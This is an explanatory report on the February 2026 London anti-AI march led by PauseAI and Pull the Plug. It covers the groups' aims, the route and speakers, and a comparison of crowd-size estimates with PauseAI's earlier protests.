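# The February 2026 King's Cross march and earlier anti-AI protests since 2023

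## The two groups and what happened on 28 February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through the King's Cross district of London to protest against how technology companies are developing artificial intelligence. They started at the London office of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They stopped outside Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and finally outside Google's own offices. The day ended with a hot meal and a discussion in a church hall in nearby Bloomsbury. Two campaign groups led the organising. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Pull the Plug, then a few months old, wants the British public to decide how the country uses AI. The organisers called the march the largest protest so far about AI alone.

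They advertised it as the March Against the Machines. Pull the Plug used the same name for a second London march on 5 December 2026, so the two are easy to confuse. Murden (2026) covered the December march for the newspaper Socialist Worker in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. PauseAI's British chapter calls the February event the "March for AI Safety" in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the chapter's work. The two names reflect two sets of concerns, which overlap less than a joint march might suggest.

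### PauseAI

PauseAI came out of the alarm that followed GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause.

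Two months later Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. He ran a software company and, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, put that job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, the chance that it might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His worry went back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability at most tasks, and the fear is that people could not control or correct it if its goals conflicted with theirs. PauseAI's first public action, also in May 2023, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

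PauseAI uses "pause" to mean a temporary, worldwide halt to the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but was far behind the frontier by 2026. The halt would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI proposes an international agency to oversee AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. On its event page for the march, PauseAI argued that everyone has to slow down together, because otherwise one company or country would race ahead of the rest. The smaller, immediate demand on 28 February was for the heads of AI companies to promise publicly to back a pause if all the others joined in.

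In its press release for the day, PauseAI (2026) appealed to the authority of Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, whom the group had met earlier that week. Russell told PauseAI that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. The press release cites no survey for that range, so it is best read as Russell's own impression of what colleagues think. The range does explain the group's urgency, because someone who accepts even the lower figure will find most other complaints about AI minor by comparison.

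By the time of the march, PauseAI had grown into a network of national chapters and said it was active in more than 14 countries. Maxime Fournes, the global organisation's chief executive, had left the AI industry after twelve years over the dangers of AI. Joseph Miller directed PauseAI UK, which co-organised the march, and hosted the event page with Matilda da Rui, its deputy director.

### Pull the Plug

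Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. Atkinson had been a film story editor, and Lurken had helped found the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the fullest press report of the march, gives these details. The founders intended the group to be a popular movement from the start, and the February march was its first big public appearance.

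Pull the Plug wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI", not to switch AI off, as its name might suggest. In *Let People Control AI*, the statement of aims on its website, the group describes itself as neither against technology nor anti-AI. It objects to things already happening: companies training their models on copyrighted work without permission, misinformation, surveillance, pressure on public services, and the environmental cost of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. It says these effects are harsher for women, racialised people and trans people than for others.

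Pull the Plug wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would be binding. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot so that the group mirrors the population in age, sex, ethnicity and class. According to Climate Assembly UK's *About citizens’ assemblies*, the members learn about an issue, question specialists, discuss what they have heard and reach conclusions about what should happen. Assemblies usually only give advice, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 when it advised Parliament on how to cut carbon emissions. Making their decisions binding would in effect hand part of Parliament's job to people picked by lot, and no British government has shown much appetite for that. Transformer's reporter noted that climate and economic campaigns had made the same request before, mostly without success, and expected it to be difficult to achieve in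 a country that had not yet passed even basic AI regulation.

Pull the Plug planned to convene an assembly itself if ministers would not. By December 2026 it was inviting people to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

### Safety campaigners and ethics campaigners

Critics of AI tend to fall into two camps. Safety campaigners mainly fear catastrophes that future systems might cause, up to human extinction. Ethics campaigners mainly oppose the harms AI does now, to jobs, artists, privacy, children or the climate. PauseAI is in the first camp, and Pull the Plug is mostly in the second.

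The two groups have different priorities, and they also criticise each other's approach. Many ethics campaigners think talk of extinction gives AI companies free advertising by making their products sound enormously powerful, and distracts from the people AI is hurting today. Many safety campaigners think that a movement focused on data centres and deepfakes will win small reforms but fail to prevent extinction. The groups can still agree on much in practice, because slower development under tighter rules would suit both.

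Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that a campaign could talk about present harms and extreme scenarios without setting one against the other. She also described the extreme scenarios as "less likely", which is not how PauseAI talks about them.

### The smaller partners

Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox also joined the coalition, though none of them started out campaigning on AI. An Extinction Rebellion text lists the full coalition, and Salleh (2026) forwarded it to a mailing list in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*.

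Assemble campaigns for citizens' assemblies as a general method of government. It wants a "House of the People", a national assembly fed by a network of local ones. In the 2024 general election, it backed 26 independent candidates who held assemblies in their areas and won 60,000 votes between them. The House of the People first sat in July 2025 at Conway Hall in London, and its members called for a wealth tax, a ban on lobbying and an arms embargo on states that break international law, according to Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025). In joining the march, Assemble was at least as interested in how decisions are made as in AI itself, and it ran the discussion at the end of the day.

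Mad Youth Organise is a youth-led mental health campaign coordinated by the patients' group Just Treatment. It blames large companies, especially social media firms, for much of the distress among young people. NSUN's *Recap Big Tech and mental health with Mad Youth Organise* (2026) sets out the campaign's main proposal, a 4 percent "misery tax" on Big Tech to pay for youth mental health services. The group opposes a ban on social media for under-16s and would rather make the companies responsible for the safety of their platforms. It had already held a protest, covered by Big Issue, outside Meta's London headquarters, one of the stops on the march's route.

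Blaksox is older than the rest. Viv Ahmun's *BHM*, an article for Black History Month, traces it to a meeting on 1 October 2015, where more than 400 people gathered after the killing of a young Black man. The name plays on the idea that older Black men should pull their socks up and lead the young. Its founding principle is self-help, meaning that a community should look for what it needs among its own members before turning to the state. In 2026, a reporter for the independent outlet Real Media described its purpose more broadly, as equity for Africa and the Global South, and linked its presence to the harm that algorithms do to racialised communities.

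The environmental charity Global Action Plan also lent its support. It was coordinating demonstrations against data centres around Britain that same weekend.

### From Pentonville Road to Google

Pull the Plug asked people to gather at noon at 221 Pentonville Road, the building that houses OpenAI's London office. On its sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, it promised free food and hot drinks afterwards. PauseAI had told its supporters that the march would be legal, non-violent and suitable for families, and that the organisers had talked to the police about it in advance. King's Cross suited a march because the offices are within walking distance of one another.

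The day was cold and windy. A host whom Transformer's reporter identifies only as Lydia warmed up the crowd, as she did at every later stop, then handed over to the speakers. In a mocking Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Lloyd Evans (2026) recorded her asking whether people trusted "the tech bros" with their data and whether they wanted regulation now. Evans disliked nearly everything about the event, but his column is the most detailed record of the route and mostly agrees with the friendlier accounts on the facts.

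Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke early on. She warned of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. She compared the present with the dawn of the nuclear age, which she took to show that states can choose cooperation over competition. History partly supports her, since the nuclear powers did agree to limits and inspections, but only after they had built large arsenals.

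Tavera had a reason to bring up weapons that day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had spent the week in a public fight with the Pentagon over the military use of its AI. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had just declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work, and OpenAI had replaced it as the supplier of AI for the American military's classified systems. The march started outside OpenAI's office. Transformer's reporter expected the dispute to come up in every conversation, but the protesters who were asked about it had not been following the story. The reporter took this as a sign that the organisers had reached well beyond people who keep up with AI news. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a blog post by a marcher from the safety side, says that a speaker told the crowd Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, when in fact it had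 refused.

The marchers set off down the bus lane towards King's Cross station, with a cycle rickshaw at the back playing Daft Punk through loudspeakers and a number 73 bus crawling behind. Near Euston Road they stopped three lanes of traffic, and according to Evans, an ambulance with its siren on was stuck in the jam for a few minutes. They turned into York Way chanting "It's not too late to regulate", a slogan every group in the coalition could support, and diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to stare.

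Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, recounts her conversation with a man in his thirties who had seen the march go by and joined her. He asked what the demands were and what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but found them hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she talked about the energy and water that data centres use. He was a lawyer who drafted documents with AI every day. He told her that it sometimes wrote better than he did and that he was worried about his job.

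When the crowd reached Meta, six security guards in red uniforms were lined up across the entrance. Lydia led a call and response about whether people trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. The main speaker was Rachael Kent, who teaches digital economy at King's College London. She had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, worth £1.5 billion to 36 million British customers, and she offered it as proof that the law can be enforced against even the largest companies. Kent spoke mainly about the power that comes with controlling information and said little about AI itself. She argued that health misinformation spreads because it attracts attention, which the platforms profit from. She therefore wanted governments to treat platforms as infrastructure and give regulators the money and the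 powers to audit the platforms' algorithms. According to Evans, the audience got bored and began to chat.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* raises a different objection, to a speech, probably Kent's, about monopolies and companies' duties to shareholders. It points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly in AI or shares on the stock market. That is a fair point about those two firms, but it is weaker against Meta and Google, and the crowd spent most of the afternoon outside their offices.

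On the way to DeepMind a young marcher started a harsher chant, "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die", and Evans heard the others take it up with enthusiasm. Guards at DeepMind ordered people back from the entrance. Fournes's speech there came closest to stating the coalition's purpose. He told the marchers that they came from different organisations and did not agree on everything. He said that safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity had brought them there, and that they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. He told Real Media that he does not believe lobbying will move AI companies, so he encourages their employees to blow the whistle and tries to persuade the public that working in AI is antisocial.

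Tom Stoneham, a professor of philosophy at the University of York, told the crowd that companies planning about 140 new data centres in Britain had asked for 50 gigawatts of power. He compared this with the whole country's peak consumption of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. A request for a grid connection doesn't mean a data centre will be built, and developers often ask for more power than they will use. The crowd booed when an energy speaker mentioned fossil fuels and nuclear power, which annoyed at least one marcher who had no objection to nuclear power.

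Accounts differ on who spoke where at the last two stops. Evans places the energy speech outside DeepMind, and Transformer's reporter also heard Fournes speak there. But *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* places one speech at DeepMind and two at Google. The offices are close together, which may explain the confusion.

### Placards and mixed feelings

About half the placards, by the same marcher's estimate, were in PauseAI's orange and black, with slogans such as "If you can't steer, don't race". Perhaps a third came from Pull the Plug and showed electrical sockets with sad faces. The rest were home-made. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come together, and one had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". The Extinction Rebellion volunteer found the placards thoughtful and not at all hostile to technology. Many were, but at least one home-made sign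 crudely cursed AI.

The speeches were less evenly divided. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while most of the guests talked about other things. Two marchers later wrote about the day, with opposite complaints. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, complains that generic left-wing hostility to big technology firms drowned out the point of the march. It particularly objects to a chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get "back in the basement". *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by the blogger sayyesdono, complains that there was too much doom. It says that warnings about all-powerful AI came across as hype for the industry and as the worst possible basis for a popular front.

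Two blog posts cannot represent a crowd of 300, and people with complaints are more likely to write them. But the complaints are about exactly the issues on which the two camps had always disagreed. PauseAI UK judged the march a great success in coalition building, and it was one in the sense that both camps turned up and walked the whole route together.

### The assembly in Bloomsbury

The march finished at St George the Martyr, a church on Queen Square, where volunteers served rice and other hot vegan food. Dozens of people stayed for the assembly. They sat in small groups at about a dozen tables, each with a facilitator, and discussed first what worried them about AI and then what they thought should be done about it. Each table chose one person to report to the room, and someone summarised all the reports.

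PauseAI called this a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", which is about right. It was not a true citizens' assembly, because the participants were not chosen by lot, and people who have just spent an afternoon marching against AI companies do not represent the population. It introduced newcomers to the method and put safety and ethics campaigners at the same tables.

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* has the only detailed account of what the participants discussed. At the author's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things, and the conversation went well enough. People at another table reported that the only thing they could all agree on was that users should be able to hide the AI chat buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary listed extinction first, followed by many other concerns.

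The author left without knowing where that summary would go, but guessed it would go to some level of government. Real Media's reporter understood that the people at the tables had worked out a strategy for action and for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months.

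## How many people marched and who they were

The usual figure of 300 marchers is an estimate, and published figures range from 100 to "thousands". The march had no tickets or gates, no published account describes a head count, and there appears to be no published police figure.

Two news reports gave estimates towards the lower end. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* put the crowd that visited the company offices at "around a couple of hundred people", and MIT Technology Review also reported a couple of hundred. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a newsletter report on a San Francisco protest held a few days later, gave a higher number when it mentioned the King's Cross march in passing. The table lists these and the other estimates, roughly from lowest to highest.

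| Who gave the figure | Figure | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | People at the opening rally, before the march set off |
| Real Media | Around a couple of hundred | People who visited the company offices |
| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | Marchers |
| sayyesdono | A few hundred | People "out for" the march |
| Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK | Around 300 | Marchers, roughly at the peak |
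| Transformer | An estimated 300 | People present at the peak |
| A marcher from the safety side | About 300, probably 200 to 500 | People who "showed up" |
| PauseAI, in its press release | More than 300 | People who marched |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | Everyone over the whole day, including the assembly |
| Organisers, quoted by Platformer | Up to 500 | Not stated |
| Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer | "Thousands" | People marching with her |

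### Why the counts differ

The lowest figure is for the warm-up rally on Pentonville Road, where Evans saw 100 activists. He gave no number for the march itself. People often arrive late for a march, so there could have been two or three times as many an hour later. His column appeared in The Spectator's issue of 18 April, seven weeks after the march. It doesn't give the march's date or the organisers' names, but the route, the speakers and the meal in a church hall all match other accounts.

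Most of the remaining disagreement comes from two ways of measuring a crowd. Peak attendance is the largest number of people present at one moment, while total attendance counts everyone who took part during the day. The total is larger than the peak whenever some people leave before others arrive. Miller has explained that PauseAI's attendance figures tend to reflect the peak, whereas Pull the Plug's 500 is a total. Transformer reported the peak and the total separately, but Platformer reported only that organisers put the turnout at up to 500, which readers would naturally take as the size of the march.

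The two figures could both be right. Pull the Plug's sign-up form advertised a four-hour event, from noon to 4 pm. If no more than 300 people were present at any one time, they spent at most 1,200 hours there in total, or an average of 2.4 hours each for 500 people. Many people might have stayed for only two hours on a cold day, and at least one marcher who later wrote about it had to leave before the assembly.

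Even so, 500 looks high. It would mean that 200 of the 500 were absent when the crowd was at its largest. Few of them could have come only for the assembly. If each of its dozen or so tables seated six people, as one marcher's did, about 70 took part, and most of them had presumably come in with the march. The rest of the 200 would have to be people who joined the march briefly, like the lawyer who walked beside the Extinction Rebellion volunteer, and whether to count them is a matter of judgment.

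When a reader questioned his numbers, Miller added that moving people are hard to count and that the march, unlike PauseAI's smaller protests, was too large to see all at once in the streets around King's Cross. He called the figure of 300 "highly uncertain" but thought it reasonably conservative because Pull the Plug had estimated 500. That argument is weak if Pull the Plug was counting everyone who came during the day, since a total of 500 would not show that a peak of 300 was too low.

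Only the safety-minded marcher gave a range with an estimate. This marcher's best guess, an impression from inside the crowd, was 300 people, with an 80 percent chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. The range extends further above 300 than below it, so the marcher thought 300 was more likely to be far too low than far too high.

The repeated figure of 300 is weaker evidence than it looks, because later reports could have taken it from PauseAI, which announced "more than 300" on the day of the march. Transformer's reporter did not say who had estimated the peak at 300. The reports of a couple of hundred are useful because their writers evidently did not take PauseAI's figure, but they are vague. "A couple of hundred" could mean 180 people or 280, and a reporter might have formed that impression at just one of the stops.

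The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer who wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people" was almost certainly wrong about the number. Her figure is at least four times what even Pull the Plug claimed for the whole day. Organisers have reason to announce a big turnout, and neither group would have claimed only hundreds if thousands had come. The volunteer spent at least part of the march near the front, where most of the crowd would have been behind her.

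Politics doesn't fully explain the spread in the estimates. A hostile columnist gave the lowest number and a committed activist the highest, but Real Media, which was as sympathetic to the march as any outlet that covered it, also gave one of the lowest.

### The people in the crowd

Nobody surveyed the marchers, so information about them comes from the people reporters and bloggers happened to meet. Their accounts give an idea of the crowd's variety but don't show how common each kind of marcher was.

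Many of the people who spoke to Transformer's reporter raised environmental concerns about data centres and the water they use. Several thought that people mostly use AI for frivolous things such as making memes, doubted that most people needed AI tools at all, and feared that relying on them could harm cognitive development. A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Unlike a pause, which would leave existing models in use, his scheme would restrict what people do with AI.

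Others were worried about their work. One of the three picture-book authors and illustrators said that AI was scraping her community's work, regurgitating it and replacing the people who made it. Her friend wondered whether they might one day not have to make work, and the group feared a "crushing of creativity" that would affect everyone. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer met teachers, programmers, artists and writers who had similar worries. She had come partly as a mother and as a creative worker who depends on technology for her job.

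She also heard people talk about a loss of control, by which they meant that AI systems were appearing in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked whether people wanted them. In PauseAI's press release, Stuart Russell used the same phrase for the prospect of humans losing control to a superintelligence. Marchers with either concern could have agreed with the same placard about losing control but understood it differently.

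The march also drew people from the fields where worry about extinction has been most common, such as universities, technology and policy. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer that he doubted current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but that the speed of progress had alarmed him. Asked for his main concern, he cited the paperclip thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them, including people. He said he was no luddite but "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity".

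The crowd included both first-time and experienced protesters. The safety-minded marcher had never been on a demonstration before, and PauseAI UK says that a large fraction of its members had done no grassroots campaigning before they joined. Another marcher said that a member of their extended family, a long-standing Extinction Rebellion supporter who had also been to earlier PauseAI protests, had spoken of a "rent-a-mob crowd". The marcher took this to mean people who go to every left-wing demonstration. The remark is second-hand and unkind, but it fits a coalition whose smaller partners could call on supporters from other campaigns.

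### PauseAI's share of the march

PauseAI had held most of its earlier protests alone, so a comparison with them depends on how many of the February marchers were its own supporters. Before the march, Miller explained in a set of short forum posts, *Joseph Miller's quick takes*, that PauseAI would have its own sign-up page and demands to keep its message on the risks of future AI. He expected some misgivings from safety campaigners, who in his experience liked the idea of a broad coalition more than actually working with groups that did not emphasise extinction.

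The only numbers for PauseAI alone come from the sign-up page. What seems to be an early version of the page, titled "March Against the Machines", showed 24 people going. By 5 February PauseAI had changed the title to "AI Safety March", and 92 people had signed up. A reader who questioned Miller about PauseAI's growth put the final number at 227, and Miller did not dispute it. If that figure is right, more than half the sign-ups came in roughly the last three weeks.

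The crowd of 300 included Pull the Plug's supporters, but the 227 sign-ups did not, because those supporters had registered on a separate form, as the same reader pointed out. The two figures therefore don't show that more people came than had registered, which would be unusual for a free event, since people who sign up often don't come.

Miller wrote in a review of PauseAI UK's year that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were represented in equal numbers, but another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. In a crowd of 300, PauseAI would have had 150 people by the first estimate and 75 by the second.

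Miller's estimate is the better supported, though he had an interest in it. The other marcher based the three-to-one guess on sign-ups and the look of the crowd. But Pull the Plug's form displayed no running total, and Miller, who had worked with Pull the Plug's organisers, says PauseAI had more sign-ups. If only 75 PauseAI supporters came, two-thirds of the people on its list stayed at home, compared with one-third if 150 came. The higher turnout is more plausible, although both are possible in late February.

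About half the placards were in PauseAI's colours, which also suggests that the group was well represented, but they are weak evidence of allegiance because people were handing them out. The safety-minded marcher and a girlfriend got theirs at the start, and could not tell afterwards which group had brought most of the crowd. The mood of the day does not settle this either, because the marcher thought the hostility to big technology companies came from the speakers, most of whom had probably come through Pull the Plug or its partners. sayyesdono thought PauseAI was an equal partner, at least in how the organisers presented the march.

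Dividing the marchers cleanly between the two main groups is somewhat artificial. Miller thought 150 was a slight underestimate of PauseAI's following because many people had come for both groups. If 50 of the 300 marchers did, and the rest were split equally, each group could claim 175; if 100 did, each could claim 200. Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox presumably also brought some people who had come for neither main group, which would lower these figures.

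The reader who raised the sign-ups argued that a fair comparison with PauseAI's earlier protests should use about 150, the number of people actively asking for a pause, instead of 300. Miller largely agreed, saying that 300 could overstate the trend because the march was joint, but he noted that PauseAI's own sign-ups had also risen. Using 150 halves the march's size relative to every earlier protest.

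Even using 150, the comparison is inexact. Some PauseAI supporters may have come because the march was expected to be large and varied, and would have skipped a smaller protest about extinction. Others may have stayed away because they disliked the other groups taking part. Nobody knows how many people PauseAI would have drawn on its own that Saturday.

The evidence supports a peak of between 200 and a little over 300 people, and a total of between 300 and 500 over the whole day. The most widely used figure for the peak is 300. PauseAI's supporters probably made up 100 to 200 of the people there at the peak, and 150 is the fairest single number to compare with the protests PauseAI held alone.

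## Turnout at PauseAI's earlier protests and the claim to be the largest

Until the summer of 2025, PauseAI probably never drew more than a few dozen people to any one place. A somewhat larger crowd gathered outside Google DeepMind that June, and about 100 people came to a protest in Brussels five days before the King's Cross march. The table lists protests with some kind of attendance figure, plus the Bletchley Park protest, which has none. Each row covers a single place because PauseAI does not seem to have published a total for any of the days when it protested in several countries.

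| Date | Place | People | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | A participant's memory |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | A reporter |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | 25 | The organiser |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco, part of an international protest | 30 to 40 | A participant |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | No figure | |
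| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | "Dozens" | A reporter |
| 13 May 2024 | London, part of a protest in 13 countries | About 20 | A reporter |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco, part of the same protest | About 12 | A reporter |
| 21 November 2024 | London | 10 | The sign-up page |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London, part of an international protest | About 20 | A reporter |
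| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen, 60 or 75 | A reporter and two other estimates |
| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | About 100 | PauseAI |

### The first year

Alistair Stewart organised the first London protest, outside DeepMind's office in King's Cross, and Joseph Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller recalled more than three years later in an interview with a local newspaper, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). They put up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. The Islington Tribune had also covered the protest at the time, and Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, in the same paper, calls it a "two-man protest".

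PauseAI's online list of past protests dates the DeepMind protest to 19–22 May 2023, so other people may have joined on later days. It also includes a protest outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Both protests began before the Brussels protest of 23 May, which PauseAI's own history gives as its first public action. The gap is only a few days, and PauseAI was barely an organisation at the time.

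Five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), a Politico report, calls the demonstration "puny". One protester worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats that could wipe out humanity, and another was a robotics student. PauseAI's Discord group had about 140 members at the time. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said most of them worked in technology or had a background in AI safety.

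PauseAI listed seven more protests between June and mid-August, four in London and the others in New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands. No head count seems to exist for any of them. The next figure is for a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, organised by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who was setting up PauseAI's American branch. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, the host suggested that about 10 people had attended, and she corrected him to 25. PauseAI's list marks this protest as not officially its own, but Elmore also ran the San Francisco part of PauseAI's international protest three weeks later.

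That international protest took place on 21 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The day before, Elmore (2023) advertised protests in seven locations in six countries in *TOMORROW*. PauseAI (2023) announced eight countries in its press release, which added Berlin and Jerusalem but left out Boston. Elmore later spoke of seven protests in total, so some of the planned ones may not have happened.

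Only the San Francisco protest has a crowd count. A participant who commented under *TOMORROW* put the crowd at 30 to 40 people and knew about 80 percent of them personally. They came from the Bay Area's overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI alignment researchers, who had worried about AI for years before ChatGPT. The participant concluded that PauseAI had not yet started an independent protest movement, but guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past during its two hours.

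Elmore told The Inside View that the 25-person protest outside Meta had attracted far more press interest than the larger October protest, possibly because reporters found a quarrel with one company easier to follow than an appeal to a summit in another country. She also said that many people in technology found small protests embarrassing, since an empty-looking event makes its organisers look weak. She disagreed, because everything she had organised had started small and grown.

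On 1 November, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, where the summit was taking place. PauseAI's page about the protest (PauseAI, 2023) gives no attendance figure. Neither does *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023), though Rowley went there in heavy rain and noted tens of police officers on bikes, on horses and on foot. The best available upper limit comes from *One year of PauseAI UK*, where Miller writes that the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when he began spending most of his time on the chapter, around June 2025. If he was counting the early British protests, both Bletchley and the October gathering in Parliament Square drew fewer than 50 people.

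### Little growth before the summer of 2025

The next protest with a reported turnout was outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported "dozens" of people there on a Monday evening, as employees were leaving work. "Dozens" should mean at least 24 but sets no upper limit. PauseAI organised the protest with No AGI, a group opposed to ever building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. PauseAI later advertised the King's Cross march as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. It was not PauseAI's first joint protest, but the description is defensible because the 2024 protest was a rally outside one building and both groups wanted AGI stopped.

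On Monday 13 May 2024, a week before a second AI summit, in Seoul, PauseAI protested in 13 countries. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) put the London crowd at "20 or so". The public broadcaster KQED counted about a dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco, down from the 30 to 40 who had protested in the city seven months earlier. The timing may explain much of the drop, because the October protest was on a Saturday and this one was on a Monday morning, when most supporters would have been at work.

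The London protest of 21 November 2024 may have been smaller still. The only figure is on PauseAI's sign-up page, which shows that 10 people "went". That is probably the number who registered. The page for the King's Cross march showed people as "going" beforehand, so the wording probably changes once the date has passed. Some of the 10 may not have attended, and others may have come without registering.

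About 20 people, according to Jones, met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. Miller was one of the hosts. PauseAI describes the worldwide protest that month as larger than the one in May 2024 and says that groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo took part for the first time. But the London crowd was no larger than in May 2024, even though this time the protest was at a weekend.

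These figures contradict two of Miller's broader statements. In PauseAI's press release for the King's Cross march, he said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". That fits the last three protests on record but not the previous two years. He has also written that London consistently hosts larger protests than any other city. That matches the figures for May 2024 but not for October 2023 or February 2024, when San Francisco had the largest crowd of known size. London's crowd may have been larger in October 2023, but nobody seems to have published a count.

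### The two conference protests

PauseAI's protest outside DeepMind on 30 June 2025 was its largest up to then. Eight months later, Transformer's reporter recalled "just a few dozen people", while other estimates are about 60 and about 75. These figures are not far apart, since 60 is five dozen, but the two higher estimates make the protest three or four times the size of the one in Parliament Square in February 2025.

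Before the event, 100 people had registered on PauseAI's sign-up page. If the final number was close to that and 60 to 75 people came, turnout was equal to 60 to 75 percent of sign-ups. At the same rate, the 227 people who reportedly signed up with PauseAI for the King's Cross march would mean 136 to 170 marchers. That agrees well with Miller's estimate that PauseAI supplied about half the marchers and makes the rival estimate of a quarter less likely.

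However, the June crowd is a poor guide to PauseAI's strength in London. The protest came at the end of PauseCon, a training conference that brought together around 60 volunteers from around the world, according to Miller. Loubser interviewed a man outside DeepMind who had flown in from Philadelphia. If most of the 60 volunteers stayed for the protest, they would have made up most of the crowd even on the highest estimate, and the number of other protesters might have been no greater than in February.

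The conference may have been bigger than Miller suggests, since PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) lists 96 attendees. That figure is probably a count of registrations, as with the November protest. Either number of people could have made up most of a crowd of 75.

PauseAI deliberately combines conferences and protests. Miller explains that people sign up more readily for a conference or talk, and the organisers can then ask them to register for a protest at about the same time. This is a sensible way to get a good-sized crowd for photographs, but it also means that part of the increase between February and June 2025 came from gathering existing activists in one place.

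The same applies to the protest in Brussels on 23 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) scheduled an hour-long demonstration outside the European Parliament on a Monday afternoon, after a second PauseCon and a conference inside the Parliament building. Around 100 people took part, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. No independent estimate seems to exist, and the figure doesn't show how many participants lived in Belgium.

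In the same article, PauseAI predicted that "over 100 people" would come to King's Cross that Saturday. This was cautious, since its own page alone had almost 100 sign-ups by early February. London had no PauseCon that week, so the march depended much less than the two previous protests on activists already in town for training, but it had help from Pull the Plug and the smaller partners.

### Could a worldwide protest have been larger?

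The international protests make any comparison harder, because dozens of people in each of several cities could total more than 300. The available counts are enough for only a rough check.

If all seven locations in October 2023 had drawn as many people as San Francisco, the total would have been between 210 and 280. It was probably well below that, since the San Francisco organisers could call on one of the world's largest communities of people worried about AI, unlike those in Ottawa or Copenhagen. If the Berlin and Jerusalem protests also went ahead, the same assumption gives a total of 270 to 360, but equal turnout is even less likely across nine cities.

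If 12 to 20 people protested in each of the 13 countries in May 2024, the total was between 156 and 260. This assumes one site per country, so the total could be higher if some countries had several, as the United States may have. But PauseAI could expect its best turnouts in London and San Francisco, so the average elsewhere was probably lower.

The February 2025 protest is the hardest to rule out. PauseAI called it larger than the May 2024 protest but did not give the number of people or sites. About 20 people came in London, one of PauseAI's strongest cities. Equalling the usual figure of 300 for King's Cross would have taken crowds of that size at 15 sites, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

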